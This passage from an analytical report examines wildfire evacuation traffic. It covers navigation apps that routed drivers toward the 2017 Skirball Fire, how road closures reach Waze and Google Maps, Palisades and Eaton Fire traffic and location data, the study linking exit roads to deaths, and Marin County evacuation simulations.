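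Evacuees may use navigation apps more now than they did in 2018. In surveys that Chan and colleagues cite, more than half of smartphone owners used online maps or navigation daily. Still, given the wildfire surveys, modelers have good reason to include a run in which about 10 percent of evacuees follow apps, and little reason to treat 50 percent as typical.

### Which roads people take

Wong and colleagues asked evacuees what type of road they had used for more than half the trip. Highways were the most common answer, given by 62 percent in Southern California, 38 percent in the Carr Fire and 32 percent in Northern California. Only 3 to 5 percent had mainly used local roads, while 17 to 35 percent had used no single type for most of the trip. Many app detours would not show up in these answers, because a driver who spent ten minutes on side streets and then forty on a highway would be counted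 as a highway user.

The survey doesn't show whether people took the shortest, the fastest or the most familiar road. Beyki and colleagues report a preference for familiar roads, and Zhao and Wong acknowledge that distance isn't the only influence on the choice. Researchers have only recently begun to study the routes themselves. Jiang, Lovreglio and colleagues (2026), in *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data*, cite Brachman and colleagues (2020) and a 2023 study by Wong and others as examples.

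Many evacuees also didn't drive straight from home to safety. Between 60 and 80 percent made at least one trip before evacuating, for example to pick up relatives or supplies, and 42 to 48 percent went on to more than one destination. The simulations of Paradise and the Berkeley Hills give each car a single trip out, so they omit cars that drive back toward the fire while others are leaving, whose drivers may also be using navigation.

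### Traffic during the Palisades Fire

Traffic data can show where congestion formed without relying on people's memories. INRIX's *Learning from the Palisades Fire* describes a University of Maryland study that used the company's data to examine the evacuation of Pacific Palisades, a Los Angeles neighborhood, on January 7, 2025. The researchers compared traffic that day with traffic on December 3, 2024, also a Tuesday.

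The first report of the fire came at about 10:30 a.m. By 11:00, eastbound traffic on parts of Sunset Boulevard was slowing. By 11:15 the slowdown reached Temescal Canyon Road, and by 11:45 cars were moving at 8 miles an hour. At that intersection, drivers could stay on Sunset or turn south toward the Pacific Coast Highway. Temescal Canyon Road had slowed to 11 miles an hour by noon, and the coast highway to 12 by 1:00 p.m.

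Jiang and colleagues' timeline puts the first evacuation order at noon. (In one passage they write that it came ten hours after the fire started, but their calculations include orders from noon onward.) Sunset was therefore jammed before officials ordered anyone to leave. A simulation that starts at the order with empty roads would leave out this congestion.

Between noon and 1:00 p.m., 59 percent more vehicles than normal left the Palisades, and 43 percent of them used Sunset, up from 26 percent on the ordinary day. For every 100 vehicles that normally leave in that hour, 26 take Sunset and 74 go another way. During the fire, about 68 took Sunset and 91 went another way. Sunset carried more than two and a half times its usual outbound traffic, while the other exits together carried only about a fifth more than usual.

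This could mean that drivers crowded onto the road they knew and left room elsewhere, as in the two-exit town, although the other roads were also slow and fire may have cut off access to some of them. The reported speeds suggest that turning south at Temescal Canyon Road could have saved drivers a lot of time, but only for perhaps half an hour before that road jammed too. To help, an app would have had to detect the faster route almost immediately.

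At 3:15 p.m., data stopped coming in from the western section of Sunset because traffic was too slow. INRIX says that fire soon engulfed both sides of the road and that police told people to continue on foot. A routing service using similar data would need to recognize that the missing readings meant the road was blocked, not empty.

INRIX also quotes public feedback from official reviews of the fire. Residents said there was no recognized central source for the latest evacuation routes, and some came to blocked roads where nobody was directing traffic. These problems give people more reason to turn to an app, though the feedback doesn't show how many did.

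### What Facebook data show

Jiang and colleagues studied the Palisades Fire and the Eaton Fire, which started the same evening near Altadena, about 40 miles away. Facebook gave them counts of users who had location services turned on, grouped into 2.4-kilometer-wide squares and eight-hour periods. To protect privacy, Facebook removes small counts, adds random noise and blends each square with its neighbors. The researchers treated a drop in users below the average of the previous 45 days as evacuation.

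In the Palisades evacuation zones, the average drop peaked at about 60 percent, compared with about 40 percent in the Eaton zones. The contrast is clearest within Altadena, where the eastern part got its evacuation order at about 8:00 p.m. on January 7 and people began to leave soon afterward. The western part got its order at 3:25 a.m., more than nine hours after the fire started, and its evacuation rate rose only after that. Jiang and colleagues count 17 deaths from the Eaton Fire, 15 of them in the area with the 3:25 order.

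The departure curves are less reliable. Jiang and colleagues' formula adds up the number of people missing in each eight-hour period, so someone who left in the first period and stayed away counts again in every later one. If everyone left in the first of nine periods and nobody came back, the curve would reach only 33 percent after 24 hours. The paper's figure of about 40 percent after 24 hours is therefore not evidence that most people left after the first 24 hours. Their measure of delay has the same problem, because it keeps growing for as long as evacuees stay away. These curves are unsuitable for setting departure times in a simulation.

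A second set of Facebook data records movements between squares. The average distance of trips out of the danger area rose from 7.6 to 9.3 kilometers in the Palisades Fire, but only from 4.4 to 4.6 in the Eaton Fire. The data include ordinary trips, since the number of movements was only 12 and 9 percent above normal, respectively. Any trip within a square is also recorded as zero kilometers. The short distances still agree with the California surveys.

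Surveys are a better source than location data for where evacuees went. Jiang and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of trips ended in residential areas and 3 percent at hotels or motels. They divided the trips to each square according to its land use, without observing which buildings people stopped at. If a square was 80 percent housing, they counted 80 percent of the trips there as residential, even if everyone was going to its one hotel. In Wong and colleagues' surveys, 13 to 23 percent of evacuees stayed at a hotel or motel. Some of the gap may reflect differences between the fires, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method undercounts trips to hotels.

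### Why a location trace doesn't reveal an app

The Facebook data can't show routes because it records only the map squares where each trip started and ended. More detailed phone records can show which roads a car took, but not why the driver chose them.

Location traces show which way drivers went, but not whether they were following an app. Suppose 100 cars reach a fork and 30 turn onto a side street. If an app was recommending the side street, at most 30 drivers were following it, and possibly none were. They may have known the street, seen smoke ahead, obeyed a police officer or followed the car in front. If the app was recommending the main road, any drivers following it are among the other 70, and their traces look the same as those of drivers who never considered turning.

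Phone location data also leave out some evacuees. Facebook's data include only users who share their location, so people without smartphones are missing. Measuring navigation app use within this group would probably overestimate it for the whole population.

Pairing each trace with the route the app recommended at that minute would give stronger evidence, but the app company would have to supply those routes. Researchers could also ask drivers to share their location history and explain each turn. A closure that appears only in the apps, like the one on Tait Avenue in Los Gatos, can also help. A cell network failure during an evacuation might offer a similar comparison, but the fire and the traffic jams would be changing at the same time.

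### Exit roads and deaths

Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, studied wildfire deaths rather than the routes people drove. They compiled 342 deaths in US wildfires from 2008 to 2024, according to the university's press release, *Six roads to safety*. Lead author Caitlin Fong explains in Hawaii Public Radio's *Why 6 is the magic number of evacuation routes for wildfire survival* (2026) that the team assigned each death to the community where the person lived, counted the major roads crossing its boundary, and compared that number with cumulative deaths per resident. The death rate rose steeply in communities with six or fewer major roads out, and having more than six brought no further benefit.

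Fong explained to ABC7 News that a town with enough roads may still be able to evacuate after fire closes one or two of them. Paradise may be an example, since fire closed at least two of its four southern roads for most of the evacuation. Its mayor, Steve Crowder, told the station that utility poles also fell across evacuation routes, so drivers had to turn around and find another way.

The number of exits could therefore affect survival, but the association is weak evidence for a threshold of six. Three communities account for 181 of the 342 deaths: Lahaina, Hawaii (102 deaths, four exits by the study's count), Paradise (66 deaths, six exits) and Berry Creek, California (13 deaths, two exits). The threshold may partly reflect the deaths in Paradise alone. Fong says in the release that it held across regions and communities of different sizes, which counts against this objection. A stronger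 check would be to repeat the analysis without each of the three communities in turn. The exit count is also uncertain, because the reconstruction by Maranghides and colleagues describes only five ways out of Paradise.

Community size could produce a similar pattern even if roads had no effect. Two deaths are a rate of 4 per 1,000 residents in a village of 500 but 0.05 per 1,000 in a town of 40,000, and villages also tend to have fewer roads. According to Fong, the team counted exits for the communities that victims came from. If the comparison included only those communities, it left out places with one or two exits where a fire killed nobody.

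Todd Lando, a fire battalion chief in Marin County, raises another objection in *Wildfire survival improved by getting in car and leaving early* (Lando, 2026). Lando argues that communities with few exits often have older residents and poorer warning systems, which could cause deaths regardless of the number of roads. Lando also criticizes the study for not examining where people died or whether they had tried to leave.

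Most of the dead in the Camp Fire were at or near their homes. Lando says that eight died in vehicles and that none of the deaths resulted from congestion. The second claim is in dispute, because the Miami Herald's *When evacuation fails, should wildfire communities have a backup refuge?* reports that some residents died in vehicles stuck in traffic. The 19 victims known to have been evacuating were 22 percent of the dead, close to the share in Australia's Black Saturday fires of 2009, where 35 of 173 deaths occurred during evacuation, according to Bassler, in *When are wildfire evacuations most dangerous?*

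More exits would most directly prevent deaths on the road. NIST lists several other ways people die in wildfires: they never get a warning, stay to defend their property, or delay leaving to help others or collect belongings. Another exit wouldn't prevent most of these deaths.

Easing traffic could still prevent some deaths at home, because traffic can keep people from leaving. Lando reports that Marin residents often say they would rather take their chances in the house than sit in gridlock. In Wong and colleagues' surveys, about 8 of the 123 people who didn't evacuate said they stayed partly to avoid traffic, and 2 had set out but turned back because of it. These numbers are small, but they show that a shortage of roads can contribute even to deaths at home.

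The Eaton Fire happened after the period the study covers. Altadena borders Pasadena in the built-up Los Angeles area, so it probably has well over six roads out, but people still died there, mostly where the evacuation order came late. This doesn't refute the study, which found a lower death rate above six exits, not a rate of zero, but it shows that extra roads can do little when warnings come late. The Santa Barbara researchers recommend earlier warnings and planned refuge areas as well as new roads.

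The exit count also ignores how much traffic each road can carry. The team's online map, *Wildfire Evacuation Risk Across U.S. Communities*, counts the roads in OpenStreetMap that cross a community's boundary, whatever their width, and puts every place with six exits or fewer in the same category. Lando objects that this groups Paradise with Sleepy Hollow, a Marin community whose single exit is a wide paved road along a valley floor. The count can also overstate a community's capacity, since two roads that cross the boundary separately may meet at the same junction a mile later. An app that moved drivers from one of those roads to the other would save them little time once the junction was full.

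## Apps that sent drivers toward fires, and the sharing of closure data

A navigation app can avoid a burning street only if its data shows that the street is closed. In December 2017, while several wildfires burned around Los Angeles, drivers complained that apps were sending them into neighborhoods under evacuation orders. Google and Waze have since given public agencies more ways to report road closures and evacuation zones. Some of these reports change the recommended route, while others only display a warning.

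### The Skirball Fire

On the morning of Wednesday, December 6, the Skirball Fire shut Interstate 405 in the Sepulveda Pass, the main link between the San Fernando Valley and jobs on the city's west side. Thousands of drivers had to find other routes through the hills, according to Carrier Management (2017). Many were commuters rather than evacuees, so they were background traffic for the evacuation, and some were heading for the streets that residents needed to get out.

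In the best-documented case, described in USA Today's *Waze sent commuters toward California wildfires, drivers say* (2017), one of the newspaper's reporters used Waze to find a route to the Getty Center museum that avoided the closed freeway. The app suggested Bellagio Road, which runs into the middle of Bel Air, where the fire was. A police officer was stopping cars at the entrance, but the app showed neither the roadblock nor the fire. On Twitter, one driver wrote that Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps all still treated the 405 as open. Another wrote that they had tried to mark it as closed, but Waze wouldn't accept the report from someone outside the area.

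The police softened their warning within a day. The Los Angeles Times first reported that the department was asking drivers to avoid navigation apps. A police representative then told Slate that people near the fires could use them with caution (*Can You Trust Navigation Apps During a Major Emergency?*, 2017). Slate also reports that officials at roadblocks had to turn back drivers whose apps had sent them there. Another spokesperson told Jalopnik that the department knew of no specific driver whom an app had led to a fire (*LA Police Ask Drivers To Avoid Using Navigation Apps*). Slate's report and the spokesperson's statement can both be true if the roadblocks stopped drivers before they reached a fire.

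City councilmember Paul Koretz made a stronger accusation. In a motion two days after the fire began, Koretz (2017) wrote that the apps had recommended streets in evacuation areas because the data showed no traffic there. In the Orange County Register's *Waze, Google Maps make traffic matters worse during Skirball and Creek fires* (2017), Koretz added that drivers sent there were in mortal danger and had congested streets that officials were trying to clear for residents and fire engines. That congestion would matter most for clearance time, but the only evidence for it is Koretz's statement, and Koretz gave no number of cars and no example of a delayed evacuee.

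A Waze spokesperson told Carrier Management that the fires were moving so fast that the company struggled to keep up, and told USA Today that the police warning was based on information from Wednesday morning. Google told Slate that it used algorithms and manual work to account for closures, and pointed to a separate fire map in its search engine. Apple didn't immediately respond to CBS News, according to *Navigation apps could pose risk in California wildfires* (2017). On Thursday, USA Today requested a route through another fire-affected area from all three apps, and none displayed any mention of the fire.

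### Why an empty street looks like a good route

The failure that Koretz and the news reports describe has four steps:

1. Fire or police close a main road. Its traffic moves to the open roads nearby, which slow down.
2. Residents leave the evacuated neighborhood, and roadblocks keep other drivers out. The few phones still moving there report high speeds. If there are none, the app has to use another estimate, such as the usual speed at that hour.
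3. The app searches for the shortest travel time and finds the empty street, because speed data alone can't distinguish a dangerous street from a quiet one.
4. Drivers reach the roadblock and turn around. This may slow traffic on the approach, but the street beyond still looks clear, so the app can keep recommending it until someone enters the closure.

Suppose the freeway is closed and the open boulevard beside it takes 45 minutes instead of the usual 15. A street through the hills is also closed, but that closure is missing from the app's data. The street normally takes 20 minutes, or 16 when it is empty. The app would choose it at either speed, so the missing closure causes the error. The lack of traffic only makes the route look slightly faster.

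No company confirmed this account of the Skirball routes. KPCC's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017) calls it possible, because nobody had sent the apps the evacuation zone's borders. KPCC also reports that residents along the pass had complained for years about Waze traffic on their narrow canyon roads, much as Los Gatos residents later did. The apps may therefore have been recommending their usual shortcuts.

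Software can sometimes detect a closure without being told. Waze marks some roads as closed automatically when traffic on them disappears, but this works much better on busy roads. If phones pass at random at an average rate of λ a minute, the chance that an open road has none for t minutes is

e^(−λt)

On a busy road where two phones normally pass each minute, a gap of five minutes would occur by chance in only about one of every 22,000 five-minute periods, so the road is almost certainly blocked. On a hillside street with one phone every ten minutes, the chance of a five-minute gap is 61 percent. For the probability of a chance gap to fall to 1 percent, the gap would have to last 2.3 minutes on the busy road and 46 minutes on the hillside street. Missing data can also mean that cars are barely moving, as on Sunset Boulevard in the Palisades Fire.

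Waze suspends a closure entered by a map editor if enough vehicles drive through it, and restores the closure when the traffic stops. This should correct a mistaken closure within minutes. But in an evacuation, residents may still be driving out along a street that police have closed to everyone else. Unless the software treats the two directions separately, Waze could respond to the residents' trips by reopening the street to drivers who should stay away.

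### Later errors

The evidence that apps similarly misrouted drivers in the 2019 Getty and Palisades fires is weak. ABC7's *Los Angeles City Hall wants mobile apps to help ease traffic* states that apps sent drivers where they shouldn't have gone, but the quotation it offers as support, from Koretz, is about cars in Bel Air and may refer to the Skirball Fire.

Two errors in 2026 are clearer, although neither sent drivers into a fire. In September, Google Maps showed the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed when it was open. *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the app sent drivers down a single-track country road all weekend, and that residents of three villages couldn't get out. *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026) also blames a software glitch.

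The same mistake could slow an evacuation. In the earlier example of a town with two equal exits and 3,000 cars, if half the drivers follow an app that wrongly shows exit A as closed and the rest split evenly, 2,250 cars must leave through exit B. Clearing the town then takes 2.25 hours instead of 1.5.

The other error involved an evacuation level. On August 6, many residents of Five Mile Prairie in Spokane, Washington, contacted police about returning home because a popular app showed that their area had dropped to Level 2 (be ready to leave). It was still at Level 3 (leave now). *Incorrect Info Regarding Downgraded Evacuation Status on Popular App*, a police notice (Preuninger, 2026), doesn't name the app or suggest that it gave anyone a bad route. But a false downgrade can lead residents to drive back toward an evacuation zone on roads that others are using to leave.

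### How closures reach the apps

In 2017, the Los Angeles transportation department reported a closure to Waze only after several checks, starting with officers in the field. KPCC reports that the department had no arrangement to report closures to Google Maps, which took some alerts from Waze.

By Thursday morning, Waze had marked 110 road segments as closed, but Jalopnik reports that the city had identified only 13 of them. Waze's total rose to about 150 later that day, according to Carrier Management, and to about 443 by Friday afternoon, according to Inverse's *California Fires* (2017).

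The delay can't be calculated from these counts, because they cover several fires and some of the roads may have closed only on Thursday or Friday. Waze told USA Today that it would normally show such neighborhoods as off limits within an hour or two. If an app sent two cars a minute toward a closed street, it would misdirect 120 to 240 drivers in that time.

Agencies can now send closures to both Waze and Google Maps through Waze for Cities, Waze's data-sharing program, according to Waze. They can enter each closure by hand or set up an automated feed, which saves a dispatcher from typing the same closure twice. They can also share a closure map they already keep in ArcGIS, a widely used mapping program, as Esri's *ArcGIS Users Can Provide Road Closure Data to Additional Consumer Apps* explains.

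An automated feed can still leave a closed road in the app's routes. Waze's *Road closure information* requires the start and end of each closure to have the same street name, and warns that a closure covering two names will probably not go through. An agency closing a road whose name changes partway may therefore need to send two closures. A closure also stops affecting routes when its end time passes, even if the fire is still there, unless another closure covers the same stretch.

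Drivers and volunteers also supply closure data. Since July 2026, drivers have been able to report a closure to Waze by speaking to the app, but Google says local map editors verify the report before they change the map. This check helps prevent false closures but adds time. According to Waze's *Create and Manage Crisis Events & Road Closures*, an agency without a feed can email a list of closed streets, with the intersections where each closure starts and ends. Waze's *About the Traffic Events and Crisis Response category* gives two addresses that people can contact at any hour. Waze also offers to join agencies' emergency drills if they give two weeks' notice.

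Waze advertises a data feed that sends traffic information to agencies and updates every two minutes. Because the feed runs from Waze to agencies, its update rate doesn't show how soon an agency's closure reaches a driver. To measure that delay, researchers would need to know when police blocked each road and when the closure appeared on phones. To find the error rate, they would also have to count closures that never appeared and open roads that the app showed as closed.

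### Evacuation zones

If a neighborhood has ten entrances and an agency closes nine of them in the app, the app can send everyone to the tenth. Marking an evacuation zone instead of individual streets covers all ten entrances at once.

Waze accepts zones from official organizations, which email each zone's boundary as a map file. If Waze has the boundary before the emergency, the organization can activate the zone by emailing the zone's name and the start and end times. The default route then goes around the zone even if the trip takes longer. Drivers can still choose the faster route through the zone unless its roads are marked as closed. Drivers headed into the zone get a warning and the option to change their destination.

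When officials draw a zone during an emergency, Waze promises only the warning about the destination. It says the app might route drivers through the zone until the map has fully updated, and it doesn't estimate how long that takes. Fire agencies therefore have good reason to draw their zones ahead of time.

Waze lists New York City, Florida, South Carolina, Georgia and Virginia Beach as pilot locations for the zones drawn in advance. All of them plan for hurricanes, and none is in California. Genasys, which sells software for managing evacuation zones, advertises a Waze integration, but that doesn't establish that an active wildfire zone changes any driver's route.

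Waze's description also covers only trips to or through a zone, not evacuees' trips, which start inside one. If the software simply avoided every road in the zone, it would favor the quickest way to the zone's edge, which could lead toward the fire or toward an exit that officials want to keep open for fire engines. Zone data would help most with the problem in the Skirball Fire, where drivers were entering from outside.

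### Fire maps and warnings

In 2020, Google began showing approximate wildfire boundaries and warning Maps users who were approaching a fire. *New ways maps and AI keep communities safe and informed* (Moore, 2021) later introduced a separate wildfire layer. The data come from satellites, public agencies and, in the United States, the National Interagency Fire Center. Google also displays an alert when a driver selects a route into an area affected by a crisis, but it doesn't promise a different route in its description of these alerts.

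Google's fire outlines are too coarse for choosing between neighboring streets. According to Google's *SOS Alerts, wildfire estimated impacted areas*, the boundary map updates at most about once an hour and has a resolution of roughly 2.5 to 3.7 miles. A fire moving at the Camp Fire's average speed on its way to Paradise could advance more than three miles between updates. Google warns that the outline can be off by several miles and isn't an evacuation zone. The boundary maps also don't cover Hawaii, where the Lahaina fire burned.

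If an app automatically avoided every road inside such an outline, it could route drivers away from safe exits as well as dangerous ones. Displaying a warning is therefore a reasonable use of this data, but drivers must then find another route themselves.

The main tools compare as follows:

| Tool | Who supplies the data | How fast it reaches drivers | Effect on the route | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
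| Road closures | Agencies, map editors and drivers | Depends on checks and processing | The app avoids the road | Waze and Google Maps |
| Waze zones drawn in advance | Official organizations | After the agency asks Waze to activate the zone | The default route avoids the zone | Pilot in five listed places |
| Waze zones drawn during the emergency | Official organizations | Warning first; routes may lag behind | May still lead through the zone at first | No list of places |
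| Google wildfire boundaries | Satellites | Updates up to hourly | Warning only | Parts of four countries |

According to Google (2025), both Google Maps and Waze displayed road closures and shelter locations during the January 2025 fires in Los Angeles. That is wider coverage than in 2017, but it doesn't show how soon each closure appeared in the apps.

Los Angeles also considered regulation. Koretz's motion would have required the fire and transportation departments to report on how they coordinated with the app companies. It was still in committee in mid-2018, when the Bel Air-Beverly Crest Neighborhood Council (2018) voted 22 to 0 to support it. In November 2019, the city council approved a separate motion calling for an ordinance on app traffic. Los Angeles City Council District 2's *Krekorian Sponsors Mobile Apps Ordinance To Ease Traffic* (2019) cites the Skirball Fire as one reason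 for it.

### Official advice on using apps

Officials have mostly advised caution with navigation apps rather than a ban. In 2017, Los Angeles police told CBS News that drivers should be careful with any app near the fires and should obey roadblocks and instructions from police and firefighters. KPCC reported that officials also wanted drivers to follow emergency notices and stay out of affected neighborhoods. The police explained that an app might lead drivers toward a fire.

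This advice suits commuters, who can usually avoid the whole area, but evacuees still have to choose a road out. An app may show them a jam or a closure two miles ahead that no officer has mentioned. The Los Angeles transportation department treated the apps as useful for this when it supplied closure data to Waze during the fires.

The companies also tell drivers not to rely on the app alone. Waze told Inverse in 2017 that it never encouraged driving in a natural disaster unless it was absolutely necessary. In its current guidance, Waze asks drivers to use their own judgment whatever route the app suggests, and Google refers them to local authorities to find out where a fire actually is. Spokane police advise residents to check the official evacuation map before going home, because an app may show the wrong status.

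These recommendations are compatible if evacuees use official orders to decide when to leave and which areas to avoid, and use the app to compare the open roads. Evacuees also need a route they can follow without the app, in case the phone network fails.

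## Simulations that combine route guidance with an evacuation plan

An evacuation plan may assign neighborhoods to exit routes, reverse lanes, delay departures from some zones or reserve a road for fire engines. A navigation app uses its own map to compute the fastest legal route for each driver. If officials reserve a road but the app's map still shows it as open, the app sends evacuees there because the road appears empty and fast. If officials make both lanes of a road outbound, the app may keep sending other drivers into town on it. Residents of a zone that should wait may see a clear road on their phones and leave early.

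An evacuation plan and a navigation app can also work together if officials limit which roads drivers can use and the app spreads traffic across those roads. Two studies of Marin County, north of San Francisco, come close to simulating this.

### Mill Valley's revised plan

Mill Valley had drafted a wildfire plan without an estimate of how long an evacuation would take, and Google Research tested the plan in 2023. Pierce and Anderson (2023), in *Improving traffic evacuations*, acknowledge that the group's 2020 recommendations for the town could not be carried out. This time, the researchers therefore worked out the changes with city officials. Pierce and Chen (2024) published the full study as *Mill Valley evacuation study*.

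The simulation covers 11,400 households west of Highway 101, with one, 1.5 or two vehicles per household (11,400 to 22,800 vehicles in total). Most leave within an hour, on roads that are empty at the start, as they might be in the middle of the night. Most vehicles update their routes as conditions change, but Pierce and Anderson don't compare results for different shares of vehicles rerouting.

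Every car has to reach one of three sets of highway on-ramps. Two lanes lead to the northern ramps and one lane each to the middle and southern ramps. These four lanes are the bottlenecks, and the city has no room to add more lanes. At 1,900 cars per lane per hour, the 17,100 cars in the middle case would need 2.25 hours to get through, however well drivers chose their routes.

The preliminary plan switches off traffic lights and reverses lanes on a few stretches of road. With 1.5 vehicles per household, the evacuation still takes 5.3 hours, and the lane to the middle ramps carries only about four cars a minute. The final plan extends the reversed section of East Blithedale Avenue 1,000 feet farther west, to a main intersection. This frees one of the ordinary outbound lanes for the middle ramps, and northbound traffic from Camino Alto has to use that lane. Its flow rises to about 18 cars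 a minute, the flow to the northern ramps rises by more than 60 percent, and the evacuation time falls to 3.5 hours.

The ramp and the longer contraflow section together save these 1.8 hours. The study doesn't separate their effects, and the ramp lane depends on the contraflow. On average, the final plan gets about 28 more cars out each minute, and 14 of them use the middle ramps.

If evacuation time is proportional to the number of vehicles, taking one car per household would have roughly this effect:

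| Plan | 1.5 cars per household (simulated) | One car per household (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | 5.3 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Final | 3.5 hours | 2.3 hours |

By this estimate, leaving the extra cars at home would save as much time under the preliminary plan as the road changes do, and doing both would save about three hours.

In October 2023, the local blog Enjoy Mill Valley attributed a saving of almost two hours to the little-used ramp off Hamilton Drive alone. A later post on the blog attributes it to the ramp, the contraflow and households taking only one car. But in the simulation, saving 1.8 hours required the contraflow and didn't require anyone to leave a car behind.

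The city adopted the final plan. In 2024 it drilled its staff, revised its evacuation routes and emphasized its existing message that each household should take only one car. It also explored using Bayfront Park and the grounds of Tamalpais High School as refuge areas. Together they could hold about 4,000 closely parked cars, nearly a quarter of those in the middle case, while others used the ramps. KTVU's *Mill Valley teams up with Google researchers for large-scale evacuation drill* describes a test of this idea with parks and middle schools. Former mayor John McCauley said cars cleared many of the main roads within ten minutes, but the organizers had not yet calculated the total time.

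The simulated cars presumably chose their routes on a map that included the reversed lanes. A real app using the ordinary map might direct drivers from Camino Alto back toward the northern ramps. Officers and signs could keep them in the right lane, but the conflicting directions might slow them down. To measure any delay, researchers would have to simulate the final plan with cars that reroute using the ordinary map.

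### Phasing and parking bans in four Marin communities

An evacuation plan can make a large difference even when every driver has live data. *Testing Wildfire Evacuation Strategies and Coordination Plans* (Soga, Comfort and colleagues, 2024) simulated four other areas of Marin County and updated every vehicle's route every 10 seconds to imitate navigation apps. The simulated fires started near each area at either 1 a.m., when all residents are at home, or 9 a.m., when many have left but commuters fill the roads.

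In the baseline, everyone drives alone and leaves at about the same time, and no cars park on the street. Driving alone makes the traffic unrealistically heavy. The county averages 2.45 people and 1.9 vehicles per household, so even if households took all their vehicles, there would be about 1.3 people in each vehicle on average.

In the table, the first number in each pair is the average travel time in minutes until an evacuee is two miles from the fire. The second is the average number of minutes an evacuee spends within half a mile of the fire, including any wait at home. Evacuees leave by zone in three phases, with shorter intervals between phases in the daytime runs than in the nighttime runs.

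| Area and time | Evacuees | Baseline | Phases 15 or 20 minutes apart | Phases 45 or 60 minutes apart | Two people per car | Street parking allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross Valley, day | 1,965 | 75 / 7.2 | 65 / 5.3 | 58 / 8.4 | 60 / 4.3 | 141 / 12.8 |
| Ross Valley, night | 4,893 | 74 / 13.4 | 53 / 8.3 | 25 / 12.6 | 32 / 5.2 | 80 / 14.6 |
| Woodacre Bowl, day | 1,356 | 35 / 4.4 | 20 / 3.2 | 14 / 3.0 | 18 / 3.2 | 38 / 4.6 |
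| Woodacre Bowl, night | 2,196 | 23 / 3.2 | 12 / 2.2 | 12 / 2.2 | 12 / 2.3 | 29 / 3.8 |
| Tamalpais Valley, day | 2,010 | 37 / 2.7 | 24 / 3.1 | 18 / 3.8 | 21 / 2.7 | 44 / 4.2 |
| Tamalpais Valley, night | 5,492 | 44 / 7.0 | 28 / 7.0 | 17 / 8.0 | 22 / 5.9 | 49 / 11.0 |
| Novato, day | 7,662 | 50 / 0.4 | 21 / 0.4 | 13 / 0.4 | 29 / 0.4 | 54 / 0.4 |
| Novato, night | 17,519 | 64 / 1.6 | 30 / 0.9 | 19 / 0.9 | 31 / 0.9 | 80 / 2.3 |

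Phasing shortened the average trip everywhere, but it didn't always keep people farther from the fire. In Ross Valley at night, 60-minute intervals cut the average trip by two-thirds but left exposure almost as high as in the baseline, because people waited at home while the fire approached. The average trip was longer with 20-minute intervals than with 60-minute ones, but exposure was much lower. In Tamalpais Valley by day, every phased schedule increased exposure.

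Soga and colleagues draw conflicting conclusions from the nighttime runs in Ross Valley. They call the 20-minute interval best in their discussion but list 40 minutes in their recommendations. The exposure figures support the 20-minute interval, with 8.3 minutes of exposure compared with 10 for the 40-minute interval.

Street parking lengthened the average trip by 8 to 88 percent. According to the report's description of the runs, parked cars were assumed to reduce a residential road's capacity by 25 percent, but the report's summary gives 15 percent. The harm was greatest in Ross Valley by day, where evacuees and commuters compete for Sir Francis Drake Boulevard. In KLD's simulation of Berkeley, removing parked cars helped little, so a city would need to test its own streets before banning parking on dangerous days.

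Commuter traffic had an even larger effect. In a separate set of runs for a 9 a.m. fire, it raised the average evacuation time from 17 to 107 minutes in Ross Valley and from 20 to 122 in Woodacre Bowl. Tamalpais Valley and Novato have more widely spread exits, and their averages rose less, from 10 to 29 minutes and from 20 to 49. Commuter traffic made no difference at 1 a.m.

### Computing routes for everyone at once

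In the Marin runs, each driver still looks for the fastest route. Borgwardt and colleagues instead compute one plan for all evacuees from a fire forecast. Their network has a copy of every intersection for each minute. If a street takes two minutes to drive, one link runs from its start at minute 9 to its end at minute 11, and the variable x for that link is the number of people who enter the street at minute 9. The program chooses all the values of x to

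maximize the number of people who reach a safe destination by minute T

under these constraints:

- The number of people who reach an intersection in any minute equals the number who leave it.
- No link carries more people than its capacity.
- No starting point sends out more people than it has, and no destination receives more than it can hold.
- Nobody uses an intersection after the forecast fire has reached it.

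If some people are still inside at minute T, the program adds a minute and solves the problem again. This finds the shortest complete evacuation, if one is possible. People can wait at a starting point or destination but not at an intersection in between, so the plan contains no traffic jams. However, it works only if households leave in their assigned minutes.

Roads lose capacity as the fire comes close, according to the formula

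capacity = normal capacity × the smaller of 1 and d / m

where d is the distance from the road to the fire in meters and m is the number of minutes needed to drive the road. Below 20 percent, the road closes. A ten-minute road thus keeps its full capacity until the fire is less than ten meters away. The rule assumes a fire that advances one meter a minute, whereas the Camp Fire averaged roughly 90 on its way to Paradise and would have covered those ten meters in seven seconds. Users can load a better fire forecast, but they would also need to change this rule.

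Borgwardt and colleagues tested the method in three places:

| Place | People | Time to evacuate everyone | Time to compute the plan | Time to update it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyons, Colorado | 8,000 | 24 minutes | 7 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Paradise, on the road network of Butte County | 1,500 | 54 minutes | 15 minutes | 54 seconds, on the town's network only |
| Alexandroupolis, Greece | 5,000 | 48 minutes | 108 seconds | 93 and 71 seconds for two updates |

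In the Lyons test, the fire suddenly grows at minute 11, but forecasters predict this and crews can redirect people starting at minute 4. The updated plan starts using a different road at minute 9, before the fire reaches the old one. An app that reacted only to current closures would still send drivers down the old road at minute 9.

The tests show that the program can revise a plan quickly enough to use during a fire, but they are much weaker evidence about real clearance times. The Paradise test moved 1,500 people from two starting points, while Chen and colleagues simulated 23,635 vehicles.

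Traffic forecasts are another weak point. *Macroscopic Traffic Flow Network Modeling For Wildfire Evacuation*, the Lahaina simulation, optimizes intersections over limited periods because traffic can't practically be predicted accurately far ahead. *A Graph Learning Approach for Network-Wide Real-Time Traffic Flow Prediction* cites evidence that traffic speeds and road capacity fell during the evacuation for California's 2020 Glass Fire. In those conditions, a plan based on normal capacities would send too many cars down the same road.

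### When only some people follow the plan

Suppose everyone in the two-exit town would normally use exit A, and officials assign half of the 3,000 cars to exit B. If a share c of those drivers comply, clearance time is

3 − 1.5 × c hours

With full compliance the town clears in 1.5 hours, and with 60 percent compliance it takes 2.1 hours. Officials who expect 60 percent compliance could assign 2,500 cars to exit B, so that 1,500 go there and the town clears in 1.5 hours. But if 90 percent comply, 2,250 cars use exit B and clearance takes 2.25 hours, compared with 1.65 hours under the original even split.

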